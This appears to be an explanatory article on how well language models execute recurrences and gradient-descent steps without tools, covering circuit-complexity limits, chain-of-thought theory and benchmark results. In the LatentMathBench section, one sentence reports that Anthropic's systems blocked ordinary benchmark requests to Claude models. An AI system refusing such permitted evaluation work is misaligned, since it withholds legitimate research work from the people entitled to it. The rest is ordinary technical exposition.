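# Can language models carry out recurrences and gradient-descent steps by reasoning alone?

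## What the question asks: recurrences, gradient steps and working without tools

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It can work through arithmetic in that text, roughly as a person does on paper, so a user can ask it for the result of a long calculation without giving it a calculator. How far the result can be trusted depends a good deal on the calculation. In a recurrence, each new value comes from the previous one by a fixed rule, and there may be hundreds of steps. A gradient step, the basic operation in training neural networks, has only a few stages in sequence but includes a great many multiplications, all of which must be correct.

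For both tasks, the user can supply the whole procedure, so the model only has to carry it out. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out), and argue that researchers have often mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning. A model that explains gradient descent correctly may still get the numbers wrong. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) point out that models now carry out explicit plans inside larger software, where one skipped or wrong step can silently corrupt the result.

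### How a language model produces text

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a long number usually takes up several. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe generation as a loop. The software splits the prompt into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through the layers of a neural network, which produces a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. The loop stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the reply. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass and yields one token.

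Each new forward pass works only from the context, which is the prompt plus the reply so far. Real systems store some intermediate results from earlier passes to save time, but a fresh run over the same text would reproduce them. Every later pass can therefore use an intermediate result written in the reply, but it does not have the same access to one left unwritten.

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) treats the ideal chain of thought as a written record of a process that moves from one state to the next, so that each step can reuse what the previous one wrote. Developers now train many models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before they answer, partly by rewarding them on mathematics problems and other tasks with a clear right answer.

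### Recurrences

The general form of a recurrence is

h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t)

Here h_t is the state after step t, meaning the values that the next step needs. The input x_t is the new information that arrives at step t, and f is the rule, which is the same at every step. Some recurrences have no input, such as "multiply by 3, add 5, and keep the remainder after division by 17", or x → 3x + 5 mod 17. Starting from 2, five steps go as follows.

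| Step | Value before | 3x + 5 | Value after (mod 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 11 | 38 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 17 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 3 |

This arithmetic is easy, but the model has to keep the state correct throughout the run, a task researchers call state tracking, and that is the difficult part.

A running total is also a recurrence, and Sinha and colleagues built their main test on one. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. It then receives words from the dictionary and must keep a running sum of their values. Tracing a computer program by hand is a recurrence too. The state is the value of every variable and the current place in the program, and the rule is what the programming language prescribes for the next instruction. A recurrent neural network, an older design,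 also computes a recurrence. It reads a text one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, its "hidden state", after each item.

The state can be much bigger than a single number. In the procedures that Panda and colleagues wrote for their tests, each line adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier results, and in the harder versions those results can come from up to seven lines back. A model therefore has to keep track of every value that a later line might still need.

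### Gradient steps

A parameter is one of the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts; the model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. The loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's predictions are. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. The learning rate is a number, usually small, that sets how far to move. A gradient step is one update of all the parameters:

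new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

If a parameter is 2.0, its gradient is 0.6 and the learning rate is 0.1, one gradient-descent step changes the parameter to 2.0 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 1.94. The parameter decreases because the loss was rising with it. *Logistic Regression*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, works through such an update for a model with three parameters, which is small enough to do on paper.

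Training repeats the gradient-descent step many times, which makes it a recurrence. The parameters are the state, the training example at step t is the input, and the update formula is the rule. Asking a model for fifty steps therefore combines the two difficulties, because each step requires its own multiplications and depends on the step before.

People use the statement that a language model "does gradient descent" to mean different things. Most often they mean that developers trained the model that way. During pretraining, the network predicts the next token in billions of tokens of text, and after its mistakes the training software calculates how to change the parameters to make the right token more likely. Developers trained every large language model in common use with gradient descent, including small ones that get simple multiplications wrong, so this training is no evidence that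 a model can calculate an update itself.

Research on in-context learning, the improvement a model shows at a task when the prompt contains examples of it, uses the phrase in another sense. Jurafsky and Martin stress that this improvement involves changes in the context and the network's internal activity, but not in its parameters. According to *Learning without training* (2025), a prominent hypothesis is that the forward pass carries out a kind of implicit gradient descent. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews the theory behind this, including a result that stacked layers of a transformer, the standard design for language models, can each perform one gradient step on a problem in the prompt. If this happens in an ordinary language model, the updates take place inside the network and don't appear in the text it writes.

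The question here concerns neither of these. It concerns a model that receives the parameters of some small model, a few data points and a learning rate in its prompt, and then writes out the prediction, the gradient and the new parameters as text. The language model's own parameters stay as they were. (The "textual gradients" in work such as *FlowBot* (2026) are something else again: written comments on how one step's output should change to help the next, with no derivatives in them.)

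### Answering at once, writing out the steps, using a tool

A model can do a calculation in three ways, and studies often mix them. It can give the result immediately, in which case all the work has to fit into the forward passes that produce the answer. Because the network has a fixed number of layers, each pass can carry out only a limited number of dependent operations. The model can also write out the steps in a chain of thought, which puts each intermediate value into the context. Or it can use a tool, meaning an external program such as a calculator or code interpreter, which runs a command the model writes and returns the result as text in the context.

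The question covers both answering immediately and writing out the steps first. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) defines working without tools as generating output entirely through language, with no code run for the model. The model may still write code, but it must work out for itself what the code would return.

The answer can depend entirely on the test conditions. When Sinha and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a running total with no written working, it failed even at four steps. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, managed more than 100 steps. These figures are useful as measures of what "DeepSeek" can do only if the conditions are reported with them.

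*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for models to solve 40 algorithmic tasks: reasoning in ordinary language, writing code and simulating it in text, and writing code that a computer then ran. Running the code beat ordinary reasoning by 31.6 percentage points, while simulating it made a difference of only 0.15 points. On these tasks, at least, the gain came almost entirely from running the program rather than from the precision of code as a notation.

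*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports a harsher version of the same comparison. Two reasoning models, of 4 and 30 billion parameters, had already completed a step with the help of a program. The experimenters left that program in the context but told the models they could not run any more code. Accuracy was 0.4% or lower, near chance, and letting the models revise their answers did not help. The models were small and the task was deliberately deep, so the figure does not carry over to larger systems. But the result shows that a high score with a code interpreter can reveal little about how well the same model executes steps in text. This matters to users of commercial assistants, which may run code in the background without making it obvious.

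### What "reliable" can mean

Suppose a model working through the example above makes one mistake, at the second step, where it writes the remainder of 38 as 5 instead of 4. If it applies the rule correctly from there, it gets 3, then 14, then 13. Four of its five steps are correct given the value before them, so grading by step gives it 80%. Grading only the final answer gives it zero, because the correct answer is 3.

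Published figures use both kinds of marking. Sinha and colleagues define step accuracy as the share of cases in which the update from one step to the next is correct, whether or not the earlier state was. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake up to that point, and the horizon is the first step at which task accuracy falls below a stated level, normally 50%. Even small error rates produce short horizons. If a model independently had a 99% chance of getting each step right, it would complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, and its horizon would be 69 steps.

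The per-step error rate is the probability that a model gets the next step wrong when all the earlier steps are right. It is not quite one minus step accuracy, because step accuracy also counts steps after a mistake. A model may well do worse on those, since it has a wrong number in its context.

For many calculations, a close answer is good enough. In a gradient step, a parameter of 0.1499 instead of 0.15 will usually do no harm, so it is reasonable to allow some tolerance, though its size determines which answers count as correct. In arithmetic modulo 17, however, an answer that is off by 1 is as wrong as one that is off by 8. Panda and colleagues round final answers to three decimal places before comparing them, and accept an intermediate step if it is within 0.1% of the right value. The rounding is strict for large numbers, where it may require eight or nine correct digits, and very lenient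 for tiny ones. If the true answer is 0.0003, a model that writes 0 is marked correct.

Language models normally pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Panda and colleagues switched the randomness off and ran each problem once, so their percentages are shares of problems solved. Those percentages don't measure how often repeated attempts at one particular calculation would be correct, which matters more to a user who needs that calculation.

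### Long work and wide work

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to illustrate how problems that take the same total work can differ in how much of it can be done in parallel. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many blanks independently, so extra solvers would speed things up. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on others, so extra solvers would mostly have to wait. The paper calls the first kind of problem wide and the second deep.

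A gradient step is wide. For logistic regression, a simple model that predicts yes or no, the gradient for the j-th weight on one training example is (ŷ − y)x_j, which is the prediction minus the right answer, times the j-th input. Once the prediction is available, a hundred people could work out a hundred entries of the gradient without exchanging a word. There is plenty for them to do. With a hundred inputs and ten training examples, the predictions need a thousand multiplications and the gradient needs another thousand. But the chain from start to finish stays short: predict, compare, multiply, average, update. (It gets longer for a network with many layers, because the gradient for the early layers depends on results from the later ones.)

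Recurrences are usually deep, but not always. Ten people can split a running total into ten parts and add up the parts at the end. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in theory learn to do something similar inside a single forward pass. Even the rule x → 3x + 5 mod 17 has a shortcut. Its values repeat every 16 steps, so the thousandth value is the same as the eighth, which is 10, and a model that gets it right may have computed only eight steps.

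Other recurrences have no known shortcut. Liu and colleagues give the example of Rule 110, in which a row of cells, each on or off, changes according to eight simple rules about neighbouring cells. Rule 110 can simulate any computer program, and a general shortcut for it would disprove the widely held but unproved belief that some problems with fast step-by-step solutions have no fast parallel ones.

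A model can fail at a recurrence because each step takes too many operations, even when there are few steps. To check their results on running totals, Sinha and colleagues replaced the numbers with two-by-two matrices, which the model had to multiply in order. Multiplying two such matrices takes eight multiplications and four additions, all on small whole numbers. Without a chain of thought, none of the models they tried could multiply even two matrices.

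## What a model can compute before it writes, and what writing adds

Every transformer has a fixed number of layers; Llama 3.1 405B has 126. In each layer, attention combines information from each position in the text with information from the positions before it, and a feed-forward network then processes the result. A layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. A longer prompt gives the model more positions to work with but doesn't add layers.

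If a recurrence has no shortcut and each step takes one layer, a 126-layer model could do 126 steps before it had to write something. Nobody knows how many steps a layer can actually do, and it might be several or only part of one, but there has to be a limit. Writing gets around this limit because a token the model has written enters at the bottom layer on the next forward pass, so the model can use all its layers again to continue from the result recorded in that token.

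### Fixed depth and the classes TC0 and NC1

Theorists study this limit with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each output 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. If every gate acts as soon as its inputs are ready, the depth measures how long the calculation takes.

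TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve, however long the input is. The gates can be AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY, each with any number of inputs, and the number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length. NC1 circuits limit each gate to two inputs, but their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the input adds a constant number of levels. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1.

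In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) summarise earlier results, including some of their own, showing that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in TC0. Each layer amounts to additions, multiplications and comparisons across the positions. Circuits of fixed depth can do all of these, and stacking a fixed number of layers keeps the total depth fixed. If a problem lies outside TC0, no single such transformer can solve it correctly at every input length. The result doesn't give the length at which a particular model will start to fail.

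### Permutations of five objects

The standard hard case starts with five cards in a row and a list of instructions, each of which rearranges the row. The problem is to decide whether the cards end up in their original order, without writing down any of the orders in between. The state is the current order of the cards, which has only 120 possible values, and every step is trivial.

Tracking the order of a row of cards through a list of rearrangements is hard to do in parallel because such lists can carry out logical operations. For example, the sequence "do a, do b, undo a, undo b", where a and b are rearrangements, can act as an AND gate. One condition switches a and its undoing on or off, and a second condition does the same for b. If either is off, any remaining moves cancel and the row is unchanged. If both are on, the row can end up different because the order of the moves matters.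 With five cards, these sequences can be nested to any depth and still change the row, but with four or fewer, deep enough nesting always returns the row to its starting order.

David Barrington proved in 1986 that every problem in NC1 can be translated into composing a list of permutations of five objects. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) use this theorem to show that if a transformer of fixed depth could compose such lists at every length without writing out intermediate steps, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

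Most complexity theorists assume that TC0 and NC1 differ, but nobody had proved it before the autumn of 2026. AI systems then settled a long list of problems in the field, but this one appears to remain open. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow judged that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. These include TC0 and NC1, although Fortnow did not name them. Separating the two would require ruling out every possible set of weights for every fixed depth. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), posted on 3 December, Fortnow gave much the same difficulty as a reason not to expect a proof of P ≠ NP soon.

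The claim about TC0 and NC1 is still an assumption, and even widely used assumptions in this field can turn out false. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, from which researchers had derived many other hardness results, as Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). That refutation does not bear on TC0 and NC1.

One version of the argument doesn't need the assumption. Real models store numbers in a fixed number of bits, often 16, and round after every operation. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with fixed precision that answers immediately can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class that lacks MAJORITY gates. Composing permutations of five objects is provably outside AC0. So is parity, which means finding whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones by computing a running total modulo 2. Such a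 transformer must eventually fail at both as the input gets longer.

This limit may only matter for very long lists. Two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to a single rearrangement, so combining neighbours in pairs reduces a list of 1,000 to 500, then to 250, and so on down to one after ten rounds. A network with several dozen layers could in principle carry out ten rounds, so the circuit argument can't explain why a large model would fail on a list of twenty. More likely, the model never learned the pairing method in training.

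The pairing trick works because combining two permutations gives an instruction no bigger than either. This isn't true of some other recurrences. In Rule 110, the row of cells from the previous section, one step depends on three neighbouring cells, so its rule has eight cases. Two steps combined depend on five cells and need 32 cases, and the number of cases keeps growing as more steps are combined. Nobody knows how to avoid doing the steps of an arbitrary recurrence one after another.

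### Why one gradient step escapes the bound

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. For squared error, averaged over N examples and halved, the gradient step for the j-th weight is

new w_j = w_j − (η/N) Σ_i (ŷ_i − y_i) x_ij, where ŷ_i = Σ_k w_k x_ik

Here η is the learning rate, y_i is the right answer for example i, and x_ij is that example's j-th input. The chain of stages is as short as the one for logistic regression, and each stage uses only multiplication, addition or subtraction. The number of stages is the same regardless of the number of weights.

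Li and colleagues note that multiplying and dividing long whole numbers, and adding up many of them, are all in TC0. A fixed number of TC0 operations in sequence is also in TC0, so one exact gradient step for linear regression is too. (Rounding after every addition complicates this, because the result then depends on the order of the additions.) The circuit argument therefore does not rule out the layers doing the whole calculation in one pass, even though the new weights take many tokens to write out.

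It doesn't show that a trained model can do it. Every model that Sinha and colleagues tested failed at matrix products, which are also sums of products.

If the number of gradient-descent updates grows with the problem, a model may not be able to compute them all before it writes. Linear regression again has a partial shortcut. Each update multiplies the weights by the same matrix and adds a constant term, so repeatedly squaring that matrix covers 1,024 updates in about ten rounds. The updates of a neural network with several layers are not linear in this way, and no general shortcut is known for them.

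### How much power each written step adds

Two sets of theorems cover models that may write before they answer. Both describe how the number of tokens in the chain of thought has to grow with n, the length of the input.

| Tokens written before the answer | Merrill and Sabharwal | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Only AC0 with fixed precision; only TC0 if precision grows with log n |
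| About log n | At most what a computer can do with a memory of about log n bits | Still only AC0 or TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Any recurrence with a fixed, finite set of states | Any circuit with about n gates |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | Any circuit of polynomial size |

Li and colleagues explain why a very short chain of thought adds almost nothing. Ten tokens, each either 0 or 1, can form only 1,024 sequences. A shallow circuit that is wide enough can check all of them in parallel and keep the one that matches what the network would have written, so it can do the same work without writing the tokens one at a time. In theory, ten written tokens therefore don't help with a list of 1,000 permutations, while 1,000 written states are enough.

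A chain of thought as long as the input lets a transformer write the state after every instruction. It can then track the five cards, do arithmetic modulo 17 and compute every other recurrence whose state has a fixed number of possible values. More generally, Merrill and Sabharwal show that t written tokens are enough to simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

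How much text a model has to write depends on the total work, so the number of steps in the recurrence can be misleading. Starting from 2 and squaring twenty times gives a number with 315,653 digits. The text has to include all of them, plus the working for each multiplication. Even a small state usually takes several tokens to write, once labels and punctuation are included.

Li and colleagues prove their main theorem by having each written token record the output of one gate in a circuit. The position encoding, the numbers that mark a token's place in the text, stores which gate comes next and where its inputs are. Attention fetches the two input values from the text, and the feed-forward network computes the gate. Each output becomes part of the text, so it is available from the bottom layer up when the network computes the next gate. This lets a shallow network work through a circuit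 of any depth.

These results assume models slightly different from commercial ones. Li and colleagues allow different weights for each input length n, and the list of numbers representing each token must grow slowly, with log n. Merrill and Sabharwal use one network for all lengths, but let its numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the combined length of the input and the written text, just enough to number the positions. Their constructions also need three changes to the standard transformer: attention must be split equally among the best-matching tokens and ignore the rest, each position must read earlier positions but not itself, and the rescaling between layers must take a slightly more general form. The upper limits on what a transformer can do hold with or without these changes.

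Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of forward passes is probably impractical. If the input has n = 1,000 tokens, a chain of length n² would be a million tokens long.

### Reading the last state: iteration heads

A model needs less than the general constructions to carry out a recurrence. Suppose the prompt lists the inputs x_1 to x_n and the model has so far written the states h_1 to h_(t−1). To write h_t, it only has to find the last state, h_(t−1), and the next input, x_t, in the text and apply the rule to them.

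The last state, h_(t−1), is easy to find because it is the most recent thing the model wrote. The next input, x_t, is harder to find because its position depends on how many steps the model has completed. If each input and each state is one token, x_t is always the same distance behind h_(t−1), so an attention head (one of several attention units that work in parallel within a layer) can learn to look back that far and copy x_t to the current position. The feed-forward network then combines x_t and h_(t−1) into h_t. Researchers call this arrangement an iteration head. Every step uses the same weights, and the number of layers needed does not grow with the number of steps.

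Each step of x → 3x + 5 mod 17 depends only on the last value, so the attention head reads that value and the feed-forward network only has to store 17 pairs of current and next values. A more complicated rule may need several layers, or several written tokens of intermediate work, for each step.

Ordinary text is less regular than this. Steps vary in length, a number may take up one token or three, and the same value may occur many times, so the model can't just look back a fixed distance. It has to find its place by matching a step number, a variable name or some other label. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction includes this kind of lookup, which finds the earlier token whose stored count exactly matches a target count. Numbering the steps in the written working gives a real model similar labels to match.

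A model also loses part of the benefit of writing if it skips states. If it writes down only every tenth state, it must still do ten steps of the recurrence at a time without writing the intermediate results.

### Suitable weights exist, but training has to find them

All of these theorems are about existence. They establish that some setting of the weights makes a transformer carry out the procedure perfectly. Whether training on text arrives at such a setting is a separate matter, and the theorems also leave out the chance that a model picks a wrong token. (How accuracy falls over long written runs is the subject of the next section.)

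Li and colleagues tested whether small transformers can learn these procedures. They trained networks from scratch on four tasks, generating new random problems throughout. One group learned to give only the answer, and a second learned to write the intermediate results first. A third group, in the "hint" setting, had to predict the intermediate results during training but could not read them back as input. Writing out a solution gives a network more to learn from as well as more sequential steps. The hint setting helps separate these effects because it supplies much of the extra information without the extra steps.

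On permutations of five objects, networks without a chain of thought mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Only networks that could write out the intermediate permutations did well. The same pattern held for repeated squaring with remainders and for evaluating a circuit gate by gate, with the largest gains for networks with few layers. By contrast, on addition modulo 7, which is in TC0, shallow networks in the hint setting did well at moderate lengths, though writing still helped with longer inputs.

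This is good evidence that training can find the right weights for one fixed procedure when the examples show every step. But it is weaker evidence about a general assistant, which must get the rule from the prompt and recognise on its own that it should write out every state.

### What models manage without writing

In *Testing for parallel reasoning in LLMs*, an early experiment on a large commercial model, meemi and Järviniemi fine-tuned a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 to answer with a single number in a single token. They mainly wanted to know whether it could do two calculations at once, but the results also show that it could do little sequential work before answering.

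One task alternated additions and multiplications, such as tracking a pile of rocks that gains 4, doubles, then gains 1. After training on 1,200 examples with two to seven operations, the model could handle up to five. When it only had to add up a list, it learned to handle at least 50 numbers, with no sign of a limit. We would expect this difference from the circuit argument, since a long sum is a wide computation and the mixed chain is a deep one, but a chain of six small operations must be far below any theoretical limit.

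The model did worse at the other two tasks when each question contained two problems. Given two permutations f and g of six numbers, it could compute f(x) + g(y) almost perfectly but could not learn f(f(x)) + g(g(y)). For linear recurrences, in which each term is a weighted sum of the previous two, it usually failed to learn even the sum of the third terms of two sequences after about 1,000 examples. It also struggled with single linear recurrences. A commenter objected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service might adjust only a small part of the model, in which case the results would understate what full training could achieve. The experimenters replied that fine-tuning had worked considerably better than putting 50 examples in the prompt, but they could not rule out the objection.

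Later models can make some use of text that carries no information. In one set of tests, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, answered 907 fairly easy competition problems with no room for working, because the experimenter began its reply with "Answer:". It got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem. Rows of dots, Latin placeholder text and repeating the problem several times helped about as much. Rewording the prompt's explanation of the filler made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that the model was merely responding to a hint that the question was difficult.

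Models from before 2024 showed no such gain unless researchers trained them specifically for it. Li and colleagues mention an older experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots as long as its normal working and did no better than when it answered directly. According to their theory, the dots didn't help because they recorded no results for the next pass to build on.

The newer gains fit the same theory if filler helps by adding width. Each extra position gives every layer another place to hold partial results, which would help with a problem that has many separate multiplications, such as a gradient step. Filler doesn't add layers between the question and the answer, so it should help much less with a recurrence that has no shortcut, unless the extra room lets the model do part of the work in a more parallel way.

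### GPT-6 Astra and the LatentMathBench results

In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performed far better without written reasoning than earlier models had. LatentMathBench tests this ability. Its original version gives a model starting values for four variables and a long random list of instructions, such as "b = b − d" or "c = c // b", where the double slash means division with the remainder dropped. The model must reply with only the final value of one variable. The test's author checked that the models had used no hidden reasoning tokens.

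Astra's 50% horizon was about four times that of the next best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times that of GPT-4. These comparisons cover only OpenAI's models because Anthropic's systems blocked the same requests to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

Part of the lead may come from guessing well. The author found that on some long tests with a single variable, Astra could predict the final value from statistical regularities without doing all the steps. Division makes this easier because if the last instruction divides one small number by another of similar size, the answer is probably 0 or 1, whatever happened earlier.

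The author then built two new versions from operations that can produce any value, which removes the most obvious clues. One uses only swaps, which are permutations like those of the five cards. The other uses addition, subtraction and bitwise XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. All the models scored lower on these, and Astra's lead shrank to about a factor of three. A lead of that size on tasks designed to block shortcuts is hard to explain by guessing alone, though subtler shortcuts might remain.

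Other tests also show a change. Subramani found that without a chain of thought, Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "multi-hop" questions, in which the answer to one part is needed to look up the next. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, the model could immediately answer, with 50% success, problems that would take a person between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set. It also measures human working time rather than steps, so it can't be compared with the LatentMathBench figures, but the gains were clearest on tasks that need serial reasoning, such as following a chain of lookups.

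### Computation depth and recurrent-depth models

The explanation does not seem to be that Astra is much deeper than its predecessors. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has said that the depth of the computation graph for the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The computation graph shows which operations depend on which, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations. OpenAI did not say exactly how it counts that chain, or whether the figure covers one token or a whole reply.

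If this reading of the figure is right, the horizon on the original LatentMathBench tasks became seven times longer while depth at most doubled. The theory allows for that. GPT-4 may have used its layers inefficiently, and a better-trained model can do more steps per layer or combine instructions in pairs, a method that works for permutations. In that case, a horizon measured on an older model is a poor guide to what a new model of similar depth can do without writing.

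A recurrent-depth or "looped" transformer, such as the 2025 research model Huginn, runs the same block of layers several times for each token. A block of four layers that runs 32 times is as deep as 128 ordinary layers. A fixed maximum number of loops still limits the depth, so the TC0 argument applies with a higher depth limit, but the argument no longer holds if the number of loops can grow with the problem. If it grew in proportion to log n, the model would have enough depth to combine permutations in pairs. If it grew in proportion to n, the model could in principle work through any recurrence with a small state without writing out any steps.

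To save memory, some looped models let later loops overwrite the intermediate results that earlier loops stored. An early loop at the next token can then read a result that a late loop produced at the previous one, so information passes from late loops to early ones without going through a written token. The chain of dependent operations can therefore get longer with every token, even if each token gets only a few loops. In such a model, filler text could add depth as well as width, since the stored results would carry the state whatever the tokens were.

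OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's architecture for outsiders to check how its depth grows over a reply. A longer horizon could come from deeper computation or from better use of the same depth, and LatentMathBench scores alone can't show which.

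## How accuracy falls over long written calculations

In theory, a model that writes down every state can carry out a recurrence of any length if the state is small. But each written step has some chance of being wrong, and a few years ago that chance was large. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tested models on three people in a line who swap places up to ten times, asking whether one person ended up to the left or right of another. When told to explain its working, GPT-3.5 was right 85% of the time after one swap but only 56% after two, little better than guessing. After ten swaps, Llama 3 70B was right 84% of the time with written steps and 52% without. GPT-4o scored at least 96% at every length from one to ten swaps, with or without written steps.

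Ten swaps among three people is a very short calculation. Later experiments run to hundreds or thousands of steps, and their results vary widely. In some, good models fail half the time after 20 or 30 steps, while in another, GPT-5 added more than 2,000 numbers and usually got the right total.

### Running totals with and without working

In one version of their running-total test, Sinha and colleagues gave the model one word per message. The model replied to each message with only the new total, so it could not write out any working between steps. They tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 steps even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

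To find out which part of the step was hard, Sinha and colleagues tested the parts separately. The models were almost perfect at looking up a word's value and at adding two numbers. When the messages contained the numbers themselves, so that the model only had to add each one to the running total, accuracy fell over time, but much more slowly than in the full task. The researchers conclude that the difficulty lies in managing the state (here, the running total) while also looking up values. Put another way, the model never writes down the value it has looked up, so it has to find and add the value within the same few forward passes. Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote the whole sum inside its answer, as in "39 + 51 = 90", which counted as an error under the test's rules.

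Models handled much longer lists when they could write out their working. In this version of the test, they received all the words at once and could reason before answering. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list on which each model still gave the right total at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written working, none of the large models they tried got past six words.

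If GPT-5 had the same chance of a mistake at every word, an 80% success rate over 2,176 words would mean about one uncorrected mistake in 10,000 words. For Claude 4 Sonnet, it would be about one in 2,000. These figures are rough because each leading model did only 20 to 50 lists.

It is also unclear how many dependent steps GPT-5 took. The experimenters capped replies at 32,000 tokens, which leaves fewer than 15 tokens per word. That is enough to write a value and a new total, but GPT-5 may well have added the values in groups.

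### Arithmetic procedures and the size of the numbers

Panda and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, on 55,000 problems. Each problem consisted of an arithmetic procedure, written line by line, and two starting numbers. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-line procedures to 20% on 95-line ones.

Wrong arithmetic explains only part of that fall. The share of outputs with no readable answer rose by about 25 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures. The prompt was also ambiguous, since it asked for every intermediate step but told models to output only the final answer. gpt-oss-120b, the most accurate model over the whole benchmark at 60%, showed intermediate values in just 15.5% of its outputs, so the averages mix calculations with and without visible working.

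For the ten models that showed their steps at least half the time, Panda and colleagues checked each line against the model's own earlier values. On average, these models completed 89% of a 5-line procedure before their first mistake, but 28% of a 95-line procedure, or about 27 lines. The first mistake was usually in arithmetic, but errors in state tracking, such as using the wrong earlier result or skipping a line, grew from 22.5% of first mistakes in the shortest procedures to 36.3% in the longest.

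Some of the arithmetic errors were tiny. Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, completed on average 51.7% of a procedure before its first error when each value had to be within 0.1% of the correct one, and 85.1% when the tolerance was 1%. Many of these errors would not matter in a calculation that only needs a rough answer.

Procedures were also harder when a line could refer to results from further back. Panda and colleagues report that accuracy fell by about 24 percentage points on average when the maximum look-back rose from one result to seven. For the ten models that usually showed their steps, accuracy fell less, from 32.4% to 22.1%, and most of that drop had occurred by a look-back of four. Using the wrong earlier result accounted for 15% of first mistakes at a look-back of one and 22% to 26% at longer ones.

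At a look-back of one, each line can use only the previous result and y. A 95-line procedure made up entirely of additions therefore computes x + 95y, which a model can work out with one multiplication and one addition. A 95-line procedure made up of multiplications multiplies by y 95 times, so the result has about 190 digits if y is close to 100.

Longer procedures also tend to produce bigger numbers, so a model might fail at 95 lines simply because it can't multiply 100-digit numbers. Accuracy on addition and subtraction was 35 percentage points higher than on multiplication and division. To separate the effects of length and number size, Panda and colleagues grouped the problems by the largest value anywhere in the correct calculation. The figures below are average accuracies for 13 of the models.

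| Largest value in the calculation | 5 to 15 lines | 85 to 95 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | 59.6% | 33.6% |
| 100 to 10,000 | 54.7% | 37.3% |
| 10,000 to 10 million | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| 10 million to 10^13 | 32.2% | 13.8% |
| 10^13 to 10^31 | 18.9% | 12.0% |

Accuracy falls by 26 percentage points as procedures get longer, even when every number is small. The size of the numbers matters at least as much. Among short procedures, accuracy is 41 points lower with values above 10^13 than with values below 100. The fall from 63% to 20% therefore overstates the effect of length alone.

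The 26 points may be an underestimate. A 95-line procedure whose values never reach 100 can't have involved repeated multiplication by large numbers, so its individual lines are probably easier than average.

The scoring also penalises big numbers. When the inputs are decimals, the reference answer comes from ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits and rounds at every step. If a model worked out a huge product exactly, its answer could differ from the reference in the last digits and be marked wrong.

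### Turing machines, one transition at a time

A Turing machine works on a tape of symbols. At each transition it reads one symbol, looks up a rule, writes a symbol and moves one place left or right. For *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026) generated 116 random machines with two to eight internal states and starting tapes of 8 to 64 symbols. The machines stop after 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 transitions.

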